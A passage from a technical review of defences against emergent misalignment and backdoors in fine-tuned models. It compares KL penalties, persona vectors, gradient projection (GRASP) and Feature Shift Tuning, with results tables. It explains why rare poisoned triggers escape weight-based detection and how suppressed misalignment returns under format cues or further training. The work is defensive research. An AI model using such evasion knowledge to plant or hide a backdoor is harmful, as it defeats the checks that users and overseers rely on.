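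The selected answers serve the same purpose as the spam filter's clean messages containing the trigger phrase. Misalignment raises the loss most on these answers, so they should give the strongest gradient against it.

### Results on the harmful data

The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the researchers' figures.

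| Safeguard | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Harmful answers within the domain | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safe examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
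| Selected safe examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |

The KL penalty and the persona vector nearly eliminated general misalignment and made the answers more coherent, but they suppressed much of what the model would have learned from the data. Selected safe examples reduced general misalignment about as much and did not reduce harmful answers within the domain. Whether that is an advantage depends on what is in the customer's data.

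Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected examples are the best safeguard overall, but their results on the larger model support this less strongly. Adding 5% selected examples reduced that model's misalignment from 40.8% to 4.0% on legal data and to 5.7% on security data, but random examples did slightly better, at 3.2% and 5.3%. Selected examples had a clear advantage only when the researchers added more data. At 50%, the rates were 0.3% and 0.4% with selected examples, and 0.7% and 1.7% with random ones. Inoculation prompting worked far better than on the small model, reducing the rate on legal data to 4.5%. The persona vector was still the most effective at preventing general misalignment, but it also cut harmful medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2%.

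Each figure in these comparisons comes from a single training run. Small differences mean little, since the KL penalty on legal data has two reported results at the same nominal setting, 2.2% and 3.0%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate also changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their answers with GPT-4o and got the same ranking, though not always the same rates. Because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, a safeguard can also lower the rate by making a model's answers incoherent. With the persona vector at a strength of 1, 0.7% of the code-trained model's general answers were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent.

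Mixing in safe examples seems to stop bad behaviour from spreading more readily than it stops a model from learning that behaviour in the first place. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested users' datasets in which some examples openly comply with harmful requests. With a small set of safety examples mixed in, 3.1% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe when 5% of the user's data was harmful, but 37.5% were unsafe when 25% was harmful. This need not contradict the success of Interleaving, because *SafeGrad* tested for the same behaviour that the harmful examples taught, and Interleaving also did little on that kind of test.

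### What the safeguards cost

The KL penalty did the most damage on redefined arithmetic, where it was the only safeguard that stopped the model from learning the task. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% on the tier that swaps plus and times, 34% on tier 2 and 38% on tier 3. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before any training.

A penalty on changed outputs should slow such learning, but the formula does not predict so complete a failure to learn. Suppose the software averages the KL term over tokens, as it does the task loss, and takes the original model as P. The prediction that minimises the combined loss is a weighted average in which the training answer has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the original prediction has the rest. With λ = 0.1, the token in the training answer would get a probability of at least 91%. Either training stopped well short of that point, or the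 penalty was stronger in practice than its nominal value.

The same penalty did not lower the score on Faroese questions, which was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already give the right words a fair probability once it has learned the format. In a repeat with five runs each, the persona vector raised the score more, from 40.7% to 48.9%. The researchers suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting, but they are not sure.

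Persona vectors work well in ordinary fine-tuning but badly in reinforcement learning. In a test on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained three times with each method and tested on 100 problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a safeguard, but ended at 66.0% with the persona vector at a strength of 1 and at 38.3% at a strength of 5. It reached 87.7% with the KL penalty, 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% with random safe examples. During training with the vector, the reward collapsed and the model failed to produce correct answers. This is probably because the model has to write its own answers while the vector distorts its activations, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers.

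Steering can also block harmless habits that come with the harmful ones. Grant and colleagues wrote their evil training answers in capitals and checked whether the model still learned to use capitals. Without a defence, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. Steering at strength 2 cut this to 50.8%, and inoculation prompting with an instruction drawn at random from three cut it to 54.8%. Stronger settings of either method prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

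Ordinary capability tests can miss other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered against hallucination while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hallucinated answers. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 3 reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger drop than in hallucination itself. But when they steered a Llama model against sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), that share rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are also single runs, so the increase in the Llama model could be noise. General knowledge scores hardly changed in either case.

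The right strength for the KL penalty also depends on the data. On insecure code, a penalty with λ = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left harmful code almost as common as before. On legal data, the same setting reduced general misalignment only to 18.4%. Raising λ to 0.3 nearly eliminated general misalignment, but harmful legal answers also fell, from 22.7% to 0.6%. A company that does not know what data its next customer will use for fine-tuning cannot choose the best λ in advance.

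Yi and colleagues computed the KL divergence penalty on 100 trusted safety examples instead of the customer's examples, which should leave the model freer to change on the customer's task. When 25% of the training data was harmful, unsafe answers fell from 53.8% to 4.2%, and accuracy on the harmless task stayed at about 94%. They also used a projection that removes conflicting parts of each update, so the result does not show what the KL term achieves alone.

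All of these safeguards take little computing time. Finding a persona vector takes less than an hour on one GPU. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that a company running 100 fine-tuning jobs would need 0.7 GPU-hours to score 10,000 candidate examples and 80 GPU-hours for the jobs themselves.

### Why LDIFS failed here

LDIFS preserved CLIP's features well, so its failure on language models is surprising. Kaczér and colleagues do not report how far the activations moved, so any explanation of the failure is an inference.

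The simplest explanation is that the LDIFS penalty was too weak. On legal data, general misalignment stayed between 25% and 27% at every value of λ tested, harmful legal answers hardly changed, and the model learned redefined arithmetic as well as it did without the penalty. If LDIFS had held the activations in place, it should have reduced at least one of these effects. Unlike the CLIP version, Kaczér and colleagues' formula does not rescale the activations, so their λ values are not comparable with the λ of 10 used for CLIP. A test at much higher values would show whether the penalty's strength was the problem.

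LDIFS also treats all directions alike. If an activation moves 10 units and 1 unit of that movement is along a direction that causes misalignment, that direction contributes only 1% of the squared distance. A penalty aimed at the harmful direction avoids this. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares the model in training with a frozen copy, as LDIFS does, but looks only at a few internal features that the researchers had linked causally to misalignment. The penalty applies only when one of these features moves beyond its original value in the harmful direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on number sequences from a misaligned teacher and penalised drift along a single trait direction, estimated from the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answers. Malicious responses fell from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on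 the main task. The lack of a chosen direction cannot fully explain LDIFS's poor result, though, because the KL penalty has no chosen direction either and it worked. Unlike LDIFS, the KL penalty acts on the output probabilities, which determine what the model writes.

The CLIP experiments used a linear probe, which tests only whether information is still in the features. A language model can keep every feature it needs to tell good advice from bad and still give bad advice. LDIFS might therefore preserve knowledge in both CLIP and language models without preserving behaviour.

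It seems less likely that the harmful change occurred on prompts outside the training set, where the penalty does not act. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high similarity between the activation changes that narrow fine-tuning causes on training prompts and on test prompts. A penalty strong enough to limit the changes on training prompts should therefore limit much of the change on other prompts too.

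### Misbehaviour that returns

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still give them often when a prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The format acted like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had deliberately planted one. Dubiński and colleagues did not use a perplexity gap to choose their harmless examples, and examples chosen that way might leave less misalignment.

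Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently false trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When they restored the instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the first case, instructions with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning also brought back some of the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that instructions revive the behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those of the original instruction. A defender could use this to look for risky instructions, but only with access to the model's activations.

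Further training can undo a safeguard even without such a cue. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep misalignment narrow, and that a little more training without the penalty made the misalignment general. The misalignment that *BLOCK-EM* suppresses can also re-emerge if training continues long enough. A company can apply its safeguard in every round of training if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it can't control how others train the model once it releases the weights.

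## Blocking an unwanted pattern in the weight updates

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, short for "gradient projection of associated spurious patterns". GRASP fine-tunes the model once without a safeguard, identifies one pattern in the resulting changes to each weight matrix, then starts again with those patterns blocked. LDIFS and the KL penalty, by contrast, restrain every kind of change, including useful ones. A persona vector targets a single trait that the trainer has to name first, while GRASP needs no description of the unwanted feature.

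### Spurious correlations in the training data

A spurious correlation is a link between two things that holds in a dataset only because of how someone built the dataset. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) creates one in a collection of restaurant reviews by keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. A model fine-tuned on these reviews learns to predict that any review mentioning ambiance is positive.

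Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o wrote the insecure-code answers following an instruction to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore contains both a task (writing code with security holes) and a persona (someone who conceals harm), so training cannot separate the two.

The harm spreads, on this account, because a model's answer to a prompt x is a mixture over the personas it could adopt:

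P(answer | x) = Σ P(answer | x, persona) × P(persona | x)

Training on the insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt. Suppose that probability rises to 5% and the persona gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. Then 4% of answers to general questions become harmful. This would also explain why training on the same code does little damage when the user requests it for teaching, since the persona is then a teacher.

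### Finding the pattern and blocking it

One can write any matrix as a sum of simple patterns of the form σuvᵀ. Here u and v are vectors of length one, and the number σ is the size of the pattern. The pattern responds to the part of the input that lies along v and adds to the output along u. The singular value decomposition is the standard way to compute these patterns, from the largest to the smallest. GRASP uses it in three stages:

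1. Fine-tune with ordinary LoRA and save the final change ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. Compute u and v for the largest pattern in each ΔW, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Start again from the base model with the same data. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The expression ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results. It gives the amount of the pattern in g, and the third stage subtracts that amount.

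In this example, the first run's change to a 2 × 2 matrix has a top row of 5, 3 and a bottom row of 3, 5. This change contains two patterns, of sizes 8 and 2. For the larger one, u and v are both (0.707, 0.707), so every entry of uvᵀ is 0.5. The third row of this table gives an example gradient from one step of the second run.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Amount of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
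| Change in the first run | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 8 |
| Pattern uvᵀ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| New gradient g | −4, −1 | −2, −3 | −5 |
| Gradient after projection | −1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

The gradient's component along the pattern uvᵀ is −5, so the method subtracts −5 × 0.5 from each entry, which adds 2.5. The remaining gradient still trains the model, but not along uvᵀ.

In practice, a little of the pattern still gets into the weight updates. The optimiser AdamW rescales each gradient before applying it, and LoRA trains the factors B and A instead of the full matrix, so projecting the gradient does not exactly project the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the leakage in 196 matrices of one model. The blocked pattern's share of the total change, by length, averaged 0.718 in the first run and 0.015 in the second.

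### Removing a feature or preventing new reliance on it

GRASP keeps the amount of the pattern in the weights, uᵀWv, close to its value in the base model. Suppose the base model's matrix in the small example has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that uᵀWv is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step raises this to 3.5, while a projected step leaves it at 3. Deleting the pattern from the weights would lower uᵀWv to 0, and the model would lose anything useful that depended on the pattern. For instance, a code model may need some representation of malicious code to recognise an attack.

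GRASP amounts to an L²-SP penalty that is infinitely strong on one pattern per matrix and zero on everything else. Like a distance penalty, it would therefore preserve any backdoor the base model already has in that pattern.

The nearest earlier method is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it as removing chosen directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. They object that somebody has to identify the unwanted concept first, but emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it. They also object that ablation removes the feature unconditionally, even where the base model relied on it for the task.

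An older approach, linear concept erasure, removes a labelled concept from activations. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the label if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. It gives a formula for equalizing these averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. In the paper's test on short biographies, erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, reduced accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gender gap in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablating a direction is a special case of LEACE for activations with zero mean and unit covariance. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that non-linear ones may still recover the concept.

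### Three assumptions and two theorems

Nothing in the algorithm tells it which patterns are unwanted. The case for blocking the largest one rests on three assumptions about the gradients. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each training example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and assume that:

- The spurious part has the same pattern, u_S v_Sᵀ, in every example. Only its strength varies. The strength is always positive and averages ᾱ.
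- The task is complex. Its average gradient has total size ‖μ‖ and spreads about evenly over r patterns, so none of them is larger than ‖μ‖/√r. Individual examples differ from this average by independent random noise of typical size τ or less.
- The spurious part is strong. ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

They justify the last assumption by how unlikely the unwanted pattern is under the pretrained model. A pretrained code model can already write code, so learning the task takes moderate weight changes. But the model assigns low probability to all code coming from a saboteur, and safety training has made such a persona even less likely, so fitting that part of the data takes large changes.

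The first theorem bounds how well the largest pattern in ΔW, with vectors u and v, matches the spurious one:

|u · u_S| × |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − a noise term proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N)

A value of 1 is a perfect match. The proof uses a lower and an upper bound on the size of the largest pattern. This size is at least the amount of the spurious pattern in ΔW, which the task and the noise can reduce only slightly. It is at most the spurious strength times the match, plus the most that the task and the noise can add. Both bounds can hold only if the match is good.

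More data reduces the noise term but does not change the middle term. With no noise, ᾱ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a match of at least 0.8 for a task spread over 25 patterns and at least 0.5 for a task spread over four. If ‖μ‖ were 2 for the four-pattern task, the bound would be −1, which would guarantee nothing.

According to the second theorem, the projection then removes nearly all of the spurious part of later gradients but at most about 1/√r of the task's average gradient, where r is the number of patterns. This limit is about 20% for 25 patterns and 10% for 100.

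### Where the guarantees stop

Both theorems treat ΔW as a plain sum of the examples' gradients. In real training, the gradients change as the model learns, AdamW rescales them, and LoRA limits the sum to a low rank. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect the method to work, but they don't guarantee that it will work in a particular run.

The measured weight changes also don't support a strong guarantee. On average, the largest pattern was 2.3 times the size of the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times in the political one. Let ε be the combined effect of task and noise as a fraction of ᾱ. Under the assumptions, the largest pattern has a size of at least (1 − ε)ᾱ and the second a size of at most εᾱ. A ratio of 2.3 then implies that ε is at least 0.30, so the first theorem's lower bound on the match, 1 − 2ε, is at most 0.39. For a ratio of 2.8, the bound is at most 0.47. The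 true match could be much better than the theorem guarantees.

If the spurious correlation is weak or the task is simple, the bound becomes vacuous. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the theory then implies nothing false. But the algorithm always finds and blocks a largest pattern, which could be the task itself if the task is simple and nothing is wrong with the data. They recommend inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, and checking that a clear gap separates it from the rest in many matrices. A gap shows that one pattern dominates, but it doesn't show whether that pattern should be blocked.

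The paper's appendix extends the method to features that need several patterns. Each extra pattern would presumably loosen the second theorem's limit on damage to the task. All three experiments blocked only one pattern per matrix.

### Insecure code

In the largest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They asked every model eight general questions, 100 times each, and measured how often it wrote insecure code on 1,000 new programming prompts. The base model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time.

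The researchers compared their gradient projection with two versions of CAFT. One takes its directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The other takes them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits activations into many features. The researchers also tried gradient projection with a labelled direction, which is the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

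| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | – | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | – | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
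| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three passes, GRASP had eliminated the measured misalignment and kept nearly all of the trained skill. This is good evidence that the largest pattern was not simply the task, and it makes it unlikely that GRASP worked just by making the model learn less. Misalignment did not return with GRASP during the three passes, but with the labelled direction it came back during the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this return to the model learning the persona along other directions.

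The claim that GRASP beats every alternative on both measures depends on the third retraining pass. After two, GRASP's task score was 86.2%, below the 87.3% of CAFT with SAE, though GRASP's misalignment was also lower. The table has no three-pass result for CAFT or the unprotected model, so it doesn't show how an extra pass would have affected them. GRASP also takes five training passes in total, two to find the pattern and three to retrain, compared with two for ordinary fine-tuning.

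The 0.0% result also doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone. If the 800 answers were independent, finding no misaligned ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which is close to the 0.5% for CAFT with PCA.

### Bad medical advice and political drift

For the other two experiments, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one pass over the data. The medical dataset contains 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong advice in a friendly, confident tone. GPT-4o rated the model's answers to new medical questions from 0 to 5 by how closely they followed the instructions behind the training data. A high score therefore means the model gave convincing bad advice, as the training intended.

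The political dataset came from real posts in Reddit's finance forums. GPT-4o classified 16,358 posts by political lean, and the training set combined all 2,385 labeled right-leaning with 1,022 neutral ones. The researchers then had the model continue prompts on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, and scored each continuation 1 for right-leaning, 0 for left-leaning and 0.5 for neutral or mixed. They also scored the financial substance of the model's answers to personal finance questions from 0 to 5.

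Both experiments compared GRASP with removing the output direction of the same pattern from the activations, either during fine-tuning, as CAFT does, or only when the finished model was used.

| Method | Medical: misaligned general answers | Medical: trained style | Political: change in lean | Political: financial substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.7% | 2.28 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
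| Ablation during use | 0.3% | 1.18 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

On medical data, GRASP cut misalignment to about a fifth and kept the trained style at its previous level. Ablation during use reduced misalignment slightly more. However, the model then refused 65 of the 800 general prompts, compared with 10 for GRASP, and engaged with only a third of the medical prompts.

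Ablation during training kept more of the trained style than GRASP did, and even more than training without a safeguard. This fits poorly with the argument that removing a feature from the activations damages the task. GRASP gave only slightly fewer misaligned answers than ablation, about four of 800 (0.5%) compared with about ten (1.3%). The comparison also does not isolate the choice between activations and gradients, because the ablation acted at 10 of the model's 28 layers and GRASP acted in all 196 weight matrices.

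In the political experiment, GRASP reduced the drift by more than half, and its model scored best of the fine-tuned models on financial substance. The base model scored better still, at 1.69, so every version of the fine-tuning made the financial answers worse.

The rightward drift also left the model near the centre on average. The base model's average lean was 0.336, somewhat left of the balanced value of 0.5, and fine-tuning without a safeguard raised it to 0.473. Some individual answers were still openly partisan. When asked to continue a sentence on the proper role of government, the unprotected model wrote a complaint about legislators forcing Americans into socialism.

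The political result does not show what the blocked pattern contained. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that GRASP improved the financial answers because the unprotected model had adopted Reddit's casual style. If so, the largest pattern may have mixed Reddit style with political slant, so that blocking it reduced both.

### Related experiments

Other work is mixed on whether blocking a pattern in the gradients is enough. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and extracted a few directions from its activations. Projecting these directions out of the weight gradient barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. Removing them from the activations during training lowered the rate from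 27.7% to 0.0%, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

The source of the directions probably matters. GRASP takes its pattern from weight changes, whereas persona directions come from activations, and Nadaf found that they made up only 0.3% of a misaligned model's weight change. In a test closer to GRASP, Nadaf built a set of patterns from the weight changes of three misaligned models and blocked a new fine-tune from using them. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Those patterns came from other training runs, while GRASP uses a first run on the same data, so the test was not a direct replication. Still, it suggests that weight patterns won't always work as well as they did in the insecure-code experiment.

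Pushing against a direction can even increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model away from a misalignment direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, while steering with random directions did not raise it. GRASP might avoid this problem because it holds the amount of a pattern steady instead of pushing it down, but nobody has tested it under the same conditions.

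All three GRASP experiments used LoRA. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment in 3.4% of answers after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, so a safeguard for LoRA covers the riskier method in that case. But the medical result shows that full fine-tuning is not always safe. One could compute the largest pattern of a full weight change in the same way, though the GRASP experiments did not test this.

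### Why a rare backdoor might escape

None of the GRASP experiments involved a backdoor, so what follows is an inference from the formulas. The unwanted feature was in every example of the two misalignment datasets and in 70% of the political one. If an attacker poisons only 1% of the examples, the spurious part is absent from the other 99%. This breaks the first assumption and lowers the average strength ᾱ to a hundredth of the strength in a poisoned example.

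The earlier task has a size of 0.5, spread over 25 patterns of size 0.1 each. If a trigger has a strength of 1 in each poisoned example and half the data is poisoned, its average strength is 0.5, which makes it the largest pattern. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its average strength is only 0.01. The largest pattern then belongs to the task, so GRASP would block part of the task and not the trigger. The trigger would need a strength of more than 10 in each poisoned example to be the largest pattern at that rate.

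Long training could partly offset this. Once the model has learned the task, ordinary examples produce small gradients, while poisoned ones keep changing the weights until the model fits them too. In the spam filter without a penalty, even a rare trigger eventually reached its full size. Whether GRASP catches a backdoor may therefore depend on how long the first run lasts.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) supports the concern. The researchers planted backdoors that made a Llama model write a word such as "HACKED", then listed the 20 words most favoured by the output direction of the largest pattern in one matrix. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker's word had an average rank of 4.75. At 1% the average was 20.35, where 21 meant that the word was not on the list, so the largest pattern carried almost no readable trace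 of the weakest attacks.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, which created a backdoor that worked on every triggered test input. Most measures of how far a weight change concentrates in its largest patterns barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, but the overall size of the changes and its variation between matrices distinguished them almost perfectly. Lelle concludes that the backdoor spreads across many matrices and is not a dominant pattern in any of them. Blocking several patterns per matrix might catch more of such a backdoor but would also block more of the task.

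## Moving a poisoned image classifier away from its starting weights

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed backdoors from an image classifier when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the training images, but usually failed at 1% or less. They addressed this by pushing the network's last layer away from its poisoned weights, the reverse of a penalty that keeps a model near its starting weights.

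### Entangled features

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They planted four kinds of backdoor. The first put a checkerboard patch in a corner of the image, the second blended a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, and the third added a nearly invisible pattern that differed from image to image. The fourth, a "label-consistent" attack, altered only images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, so no label looked wrong. For the repair, the defender had clean images equal to 2% of the training set.

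Such a network consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into an activation vector (the features), and a final linear layer (the classifier), which turns the features into class scores. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain only the classifier | 94.4% | 90.9% |
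| Full fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the classifier, train everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset and freeze the classifier, train only the extractor | 91.8% | 15.1% |

At high poisoning rates, retraining only the classifier had lowered the ASR below 5% for all four attacks. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, meaning that triggered images and genuine images of the target class have similar features. In their two-dimensional plots of the features for the blended attack, the triggered images formed a separate group at a poisoning rate of 10% but lay among the genuine ones at 1%. A linear classifier can reject triggered images that form a separate group, but not those whose features match the features of images it has to accept.

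The poisoning rate may matter because of how many training images carry the trigger, which is about 500 at 1% and about 5,000 at 10%. At 10%, there are as many triggered images as genuine examples of the target class, so the network may learn to treat them as a separate class.

Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, and these show only one attack. The table is better evidence, since the ASR fell furthest when the features had to change most. Full fine-tuning can change the features, but the old classifier already fits the clean images well, so the gradients are small. A frozen random classifier forces the extractor to rearrange its features to fit the new weights. This lowered accuracy by nearly three points and was unreliable, since the label-consistent attack at 1% still succeeded 65.0% of the time.

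### Pruning and large learning rates

Two earlier repair methods were also designed to disturb the backdoor more than fine-tuning alone does. Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. The pruning targets backdoors that use separate neurons, which stay dormant on clean images, and the fine-tuning targets backdoors that share neurons with clean behaviour.

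Its success varies widely between attacks. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested it on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. It lowered the ASR to 1.1% for a trigger that slightly warps the image, but left the blended attack at 99.3%. The mean ASR over seven attacks was 52.3%, worse than the 38.9% from fine-tuning alone.

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) changed only the learning rate. They had noticed that a high rate makes a network forget its backdoor while a low rate preserves its accuracy, so their "super-fine-tuning" alternates between the two. The rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back, and after about ten passes through the data the peaks drop to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the blended attack still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning.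 Super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR to about 8%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

That result required a clean copy of the whole training set, which few defenders have. With a tenth of it, the blended attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method work in nearly all cases with this smaller set, but lowered the blended CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Sha and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data in every attack on a complete classifier, so their results don't cover the low poisoning rates at which ordinary fine-tuning does worst.

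### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues wanted the features to move as far as they do with a frozen random classifier, but without the loss of accuracy. Their method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), gives the classifier new random weights w and then trains the whole network on

task loss + α⟨w, w_orig⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_orig‖

where w_orig stands for the poisoned classifier's weights. The term in angle brackets, called the inner product, is large when w resembles w_orig and negative when the two point in opposite directions. After every step, the program rescales w to the length of w_orig.

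This is a distance penalty with its sign reversed. For any two sets of weights,

‖w − w_orig‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w_orig‖² − 2⟨w, w_orig⟩.

If w and w_orig both have length C, then ⟨w, w_orig⟩ = C² − ½‖w − w_orig‖². The constant C² does not affect training, so adding α⟨w, w_orig⟩ to the loss is the same as subtracting (α/2)‖w − w_orig‖², the L²-SP penalty applied to the classifier alone.

Each part of the method prevents a different failure:

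- The task loss preserves clean accuracy. Because it trains the classifier as well as the extractor, the network is not stuck with random class weights.
- The inner product discourages the classifier from returning to its old weights, which still suit the old features.
- The fixed length stops the weights from growing without limit. If w were free to become −t × w_orig, the inner product would be −tC², and training could keep lowering the loss just by increasing t.
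- The random reset moves the classifier off its starting point. At w = w_orig, a step down the penalty's slope only shortens w, and the rescaling then undoes the step.

The penalty acts on the classifier, so it changes the features only indirectly. Suppose the target class has the weight vector (1, 0), and its genuine images and the triggered images both have features near (1, 0). If the penalty turns the weight vector to (0, 1), the task loss moves the genuine images' features towards (0, 1) as well. No training image contains the trigger, so the loss does not require the triggered images' features to move. They might move anyway, because all images pass through the same extractor. In Min and colleagues' plots, though, the two groups of features separated.

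The researchers tested FST on 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, with rates from 0.3% to 5%. After ten passes through the clean images, the mean ASR fell from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 82.1% to 0.4% and accuracy from 97.4% to 96.2%. The frozen random classifier had a much higher ASR on the signs, at 43.9%.

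FST needed little tuning or data on CIFAR-10. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 brought the ASR below 5%, and larger values reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Even with 50 clean images, the overall ASR stayed under 2%. Fixing the length of w made training converge sooner. The method failed at first on a VGG network, whose classifier has several linear layers, but applying the penalty to all of them instead of only the last lowered the mean ASR to 6.2%.

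The penalty seems to matter much less with a larger pretrained network. Min and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Swin Transformer on poisoned images from the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. FST lowered the ASR from 95.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. Resetting the classifier and retraining the whole network without the penalty gave an ASR of 1.9% and an accuracy of 80.4%. On CIFAR-100, the two methods gave ASRs of 0.3% and 0.4%. Most of the drop in both ASR and accuracy on these datasets therefore came from the reset.

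### Leaving the "backdoor region"

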